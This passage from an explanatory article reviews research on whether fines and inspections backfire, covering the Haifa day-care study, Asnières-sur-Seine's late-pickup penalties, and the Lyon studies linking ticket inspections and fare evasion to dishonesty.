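Critics have also questioned the data. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Econlib quoted in 2005, objected that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he could not talk to the teachers. Nick Brown, whose comments appear in Andrew Gelman's blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), doubted that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children in each centre seems not to change over the 20 weeks. A reader replied that the paper gives only one number per centre, which could be the number of children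 enrolled.

Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft of *A Fine is a Price* covers 11 centres, seven of them with the fine, including one that is missing from the published tables. That centre had 6.25 late collections a week before the fine and 6.3 during it, so the fine apparently had no effect there. The published paper lists two of the original 12 centres as having incomplete records, while the draft lists only one. Including the missing centre lowers the average increase in late collections only from 105% to 93%, so leaving it out did not create the result.

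*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a follow-up with ten centres, whose managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. This time the researchers had records for each family, and the increase was larger among families who had been late more often before the fine. Those families had the most reason to fear an unstated penalty, so the pattern fits the idea that they learned the centre was lenient. But they may just have had the most use for extra time.

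In an online survey discussed in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, people who imagined a fine said they would be late less often, the opposite of the Haifa result. But people may not behave as they predict, and few parents would have predicted what happened in Haifa.

In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began to penalise parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and explained how delays affected the staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. Any of these features could explain why the result differed from Haifa's,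 but so could some other change in 2013, because the study had no comparison group.

The Asnières figures are also good evidence that many people comply without a fine. Before 2013, parents who collected their children late received only a reminder letter, yet Deschamps and Pénin estimate that just 0.6% of collections were late.

### A €5 note in Lyon

The day-care studies measured the behaviour the fine was meant to change. *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval, 2021) instead tested whether a ticket inspection affects honesty elsewhere. Its 708 participants were bus and tram passengers in Lyon who did not know they were in a study.

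A research assistant stood beside the ticket reader and noted which of the first four or five people to board validated a ticket or pass. The assistant and a professional actor then followed the first of these passengers to get off. On the street, the actor pretended to be on the phone, bent down as if to pick up a €5 note and asked whether the passenger had dropped it, so anyone who took the note was claiming someone else's money. Inspectors had checked 204 of the passengers during or at the end of the ride.

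| Share who took the note | Not inspected | Inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who had not validated | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Passengers who had validated | 32.1% | 51.0% |

Inspection raised false claims by 14 percentage points among evaders and 19 among payers. The paper's introduction presents these figures as relative increases, but the relative increases were 27% and 59%. Payers who had just been inspected took the note about as often as evaders who had not. The table leaves out another 224 uninspected passengers who went through the same scene with an observer close by. The observer's presence made no significant difference.

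The transport company chose where to inspect, so the result could be misleading if inspectors went where people were already less honest. However, inspectors checked everyone on board rather than picking out passengers who looked dishonest. When Galeotti and colleagues adjusted for the time of day, the district, the line, and passengers' apparent age, wealth and ethnicity, the estimated effect on payers was 15 to 16 points. They found much the same effect when they matched inspected passengers with uninspected ones who had travelled in similar conditions.

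Evaders who see inspectors coming can get off, so those who get caught may not be typical evaders. Payers have no such reason to leave, so the result for them is more convincing.

Passengers' behavior also depended on who played the scene. They took the note 19 percentage points more often from one actress than from another whose acting had received better ratings, a difference as large as the effect of an inspection. The analysis accounts for who played the scene, but the share of people who take a €5 note is not a fixed measure of a city's honesty.

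Larger inspection teams had a larger effect, especially on payers. The direction of this finding is more believable than its size. In the fullest analysis, payers were an estimated 109 percentage points more likely to take the note after meeting more than ten inspectors than after meeting two to five, but a difference in probability cannot exceed 100 points. The comparison also includes only 199 passengers, and the company did not assign team sizes at random.

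### Why would an inspection make payers less honest?

Evaders probably did not take the note to win back money lost in fines, since payers had lost nothing and reacted at least as strongly. Among the evaders, 73% of those who paid the fine on the spot took the note, against 63% of those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Many in the second group would never lose any money, because the company fails to collect almost two-thirds of the fines that passengers do not pay immediately. Revenge on the company is also an unlikely motive, since the note seemed to belong to a stranger.

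Galeotti and colleagues think it more likely that passengers learned how common cheating is. A passenger who sees a dozen inspectors on one tram may conclude that many people evade the fare, and so see less reason to be honest. This would also explain why payers reacted more than evaders to the largest teams, if payers had a higher opinion of their fellow passengers to begin with.

A direct test did not support this explanation. In a survey several weeks later, payers who had just been inspected estimated that 29% of passengers evaded fares, while other payers estimated 31%. In a separate laboratory experiment, an inspection did not change what participants considered acceptable. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that passengers may think about other people's cheating only when they have a chance to cheat themselves, which the survey could not show. For now, their explanation depends mostly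 on the team-size result and the weakness of the alternatives. They could not rule out bad mood as an alternative. Inspected payers reported feeling slightly less happy and more nervous, but the survey included only 51 of them, too few for a reliable comparison.

The experiment measured honesty once, shortly after passengers got off. It doesn't show whether the effect lasted until the evening, or whether these passengers bought fewer tickets the following week. If the effect lasts only a few minutes, it matters little to the city, since inspectors in Lyon check only about 1.7% of tram boardings and 1.2% of bus boardings.

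Galeotti and colleagues suggest that operators use small teams in plain clothes, or give passengers who have paid a thank-you card or loyalty points. The cards would be cheap to test. Points worth real money would make each check of an honest passenger more expensive, which gives managers a reason to check less often.

### Do fare evaders also cheat in games?

The banknote study treats taking a stranger's money and evading a fare as signs of the same trait. This seems reasonable, because evaders took the note more often than payers even without an inspection. In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval looked for a similar link among the 279 passengers who played the 60-day ticket game.

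The passengers rolled a die in private and reported the result, as in the French poster study. They also played a bus game in which they chose whether to buy tickets, and the researchers could later see each person's choices. The study compared their behaviour in these tasks with the signs of real evasion used in the crackdown experiment, such as having no validated ticket.

Passengers without a validated ticket were more likely to lie as much as they could about their die roll. Those who had a ticket but admitted to occasional evasion were the most likely to lie only partly, by claiming a better number but not the best one. The researchers also slightly overpaid a group of students and noted who pointed out the mistake. Whether students did so was again related to their honesty in the laboratory.

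These results are a good reason to take games like the Lyon crackdown experiment seriously, but not to rely on them for exact figures. Passengers who had no ticket but denied being evaders cheated less in the bus game, where researchers could check, than their behaviour elsewhere would suggest. Even if a game correctly predicts who cheats, it may not accurately predict how much a fine would change their behaviour on a real tram.

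The study also found that evaders who had just paid a fine were more honest than other evaders in the die task, but not in the bus game. The die result seems to conflict with the banknote study, in which inspected evaders were less honest. One possible reason is that the researchers recruited these people after they had paid. Because so many fines go unpaid, evaders who pay them may be unusually honest to begin with. The die result is therefore weak evidence about whether a fine makes people more honest. It also can't be compared with the banknote study's result for fare-payers, because the die task did not test fare-payers who had just met an inspector.

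### How enforcement can work and still reduce honesty

Enforcement can reduce the offence it targets even if it makes people less honest elsewhere. Evasion on Zurich's evening trains fell and stayed lower, and drivers in Říčany were still driving more slowly two years after getting a ticket. In the Lyon crackdown game, participants evaded more the day after a fine, but evasion fell while checks continued.

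Sasaki adds a moral cost of evading to the break-even formula, which shows how both can happen. Suppose the fare is €2 and a passenger's moral cost is €2.20, so she pays even if nobody checks. The operator then starts checking 1% of tram trips, with an €80 penalty, and seeing the inspectors lowers her moral cost to €1.50. On the tram, evading now costs her €2.30 (an expected penalty of €0.80 plus the moral cost of €1.50), so she still buys a ticket. On a night bus with no inspectors, evading costs her only €1.50, so she stops paying.

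Meanwhile, a passenger with a moral cost of €1.40, who used to evade everywhere, now pays on the tram if his moral cost stays above €1.20. An operator that measured evasion only on its trams would see an improvement and miss the loss on the night bus.

Enforcement can also improve behaviour beyond the time or place where it happens. Daytime evasion in Zurich fell along with evening evasion, and ticketed drivers in Říčany slowed down at other camera sites. But those passengers and drivers could still expect some enforcement, whereas the people offered a banknote in Lyon had no reason to think anyone would check.

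In Haifa, the fine increased lateness instead of reducing it. The fine was small, and it seems to have weakened a stronger reason to be on time, whether that was consideration for the teacher or fear of something worse. More ticket checks would backfire in the same way only if more honest payers started evading than evaders started paying. Suppose 850 of 1,000 passengers pay, and extra checks persuade 50 of the other 150 to buy tickets. To cancel that gain, about one in 17 of the original payers would have to start evading even though the risk of a fine had risen.

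An operator could test whether inspections weaken any passengers' own honesty. It could inspect randomly chosen trams, then track ticket purchases by passengers with registered accounts for several months, comparing passengers who were on the inspected trams with those who were on other trams. Purchases on lines with very few checks would be the most informative, because payment there depends most on passengers' honesty.
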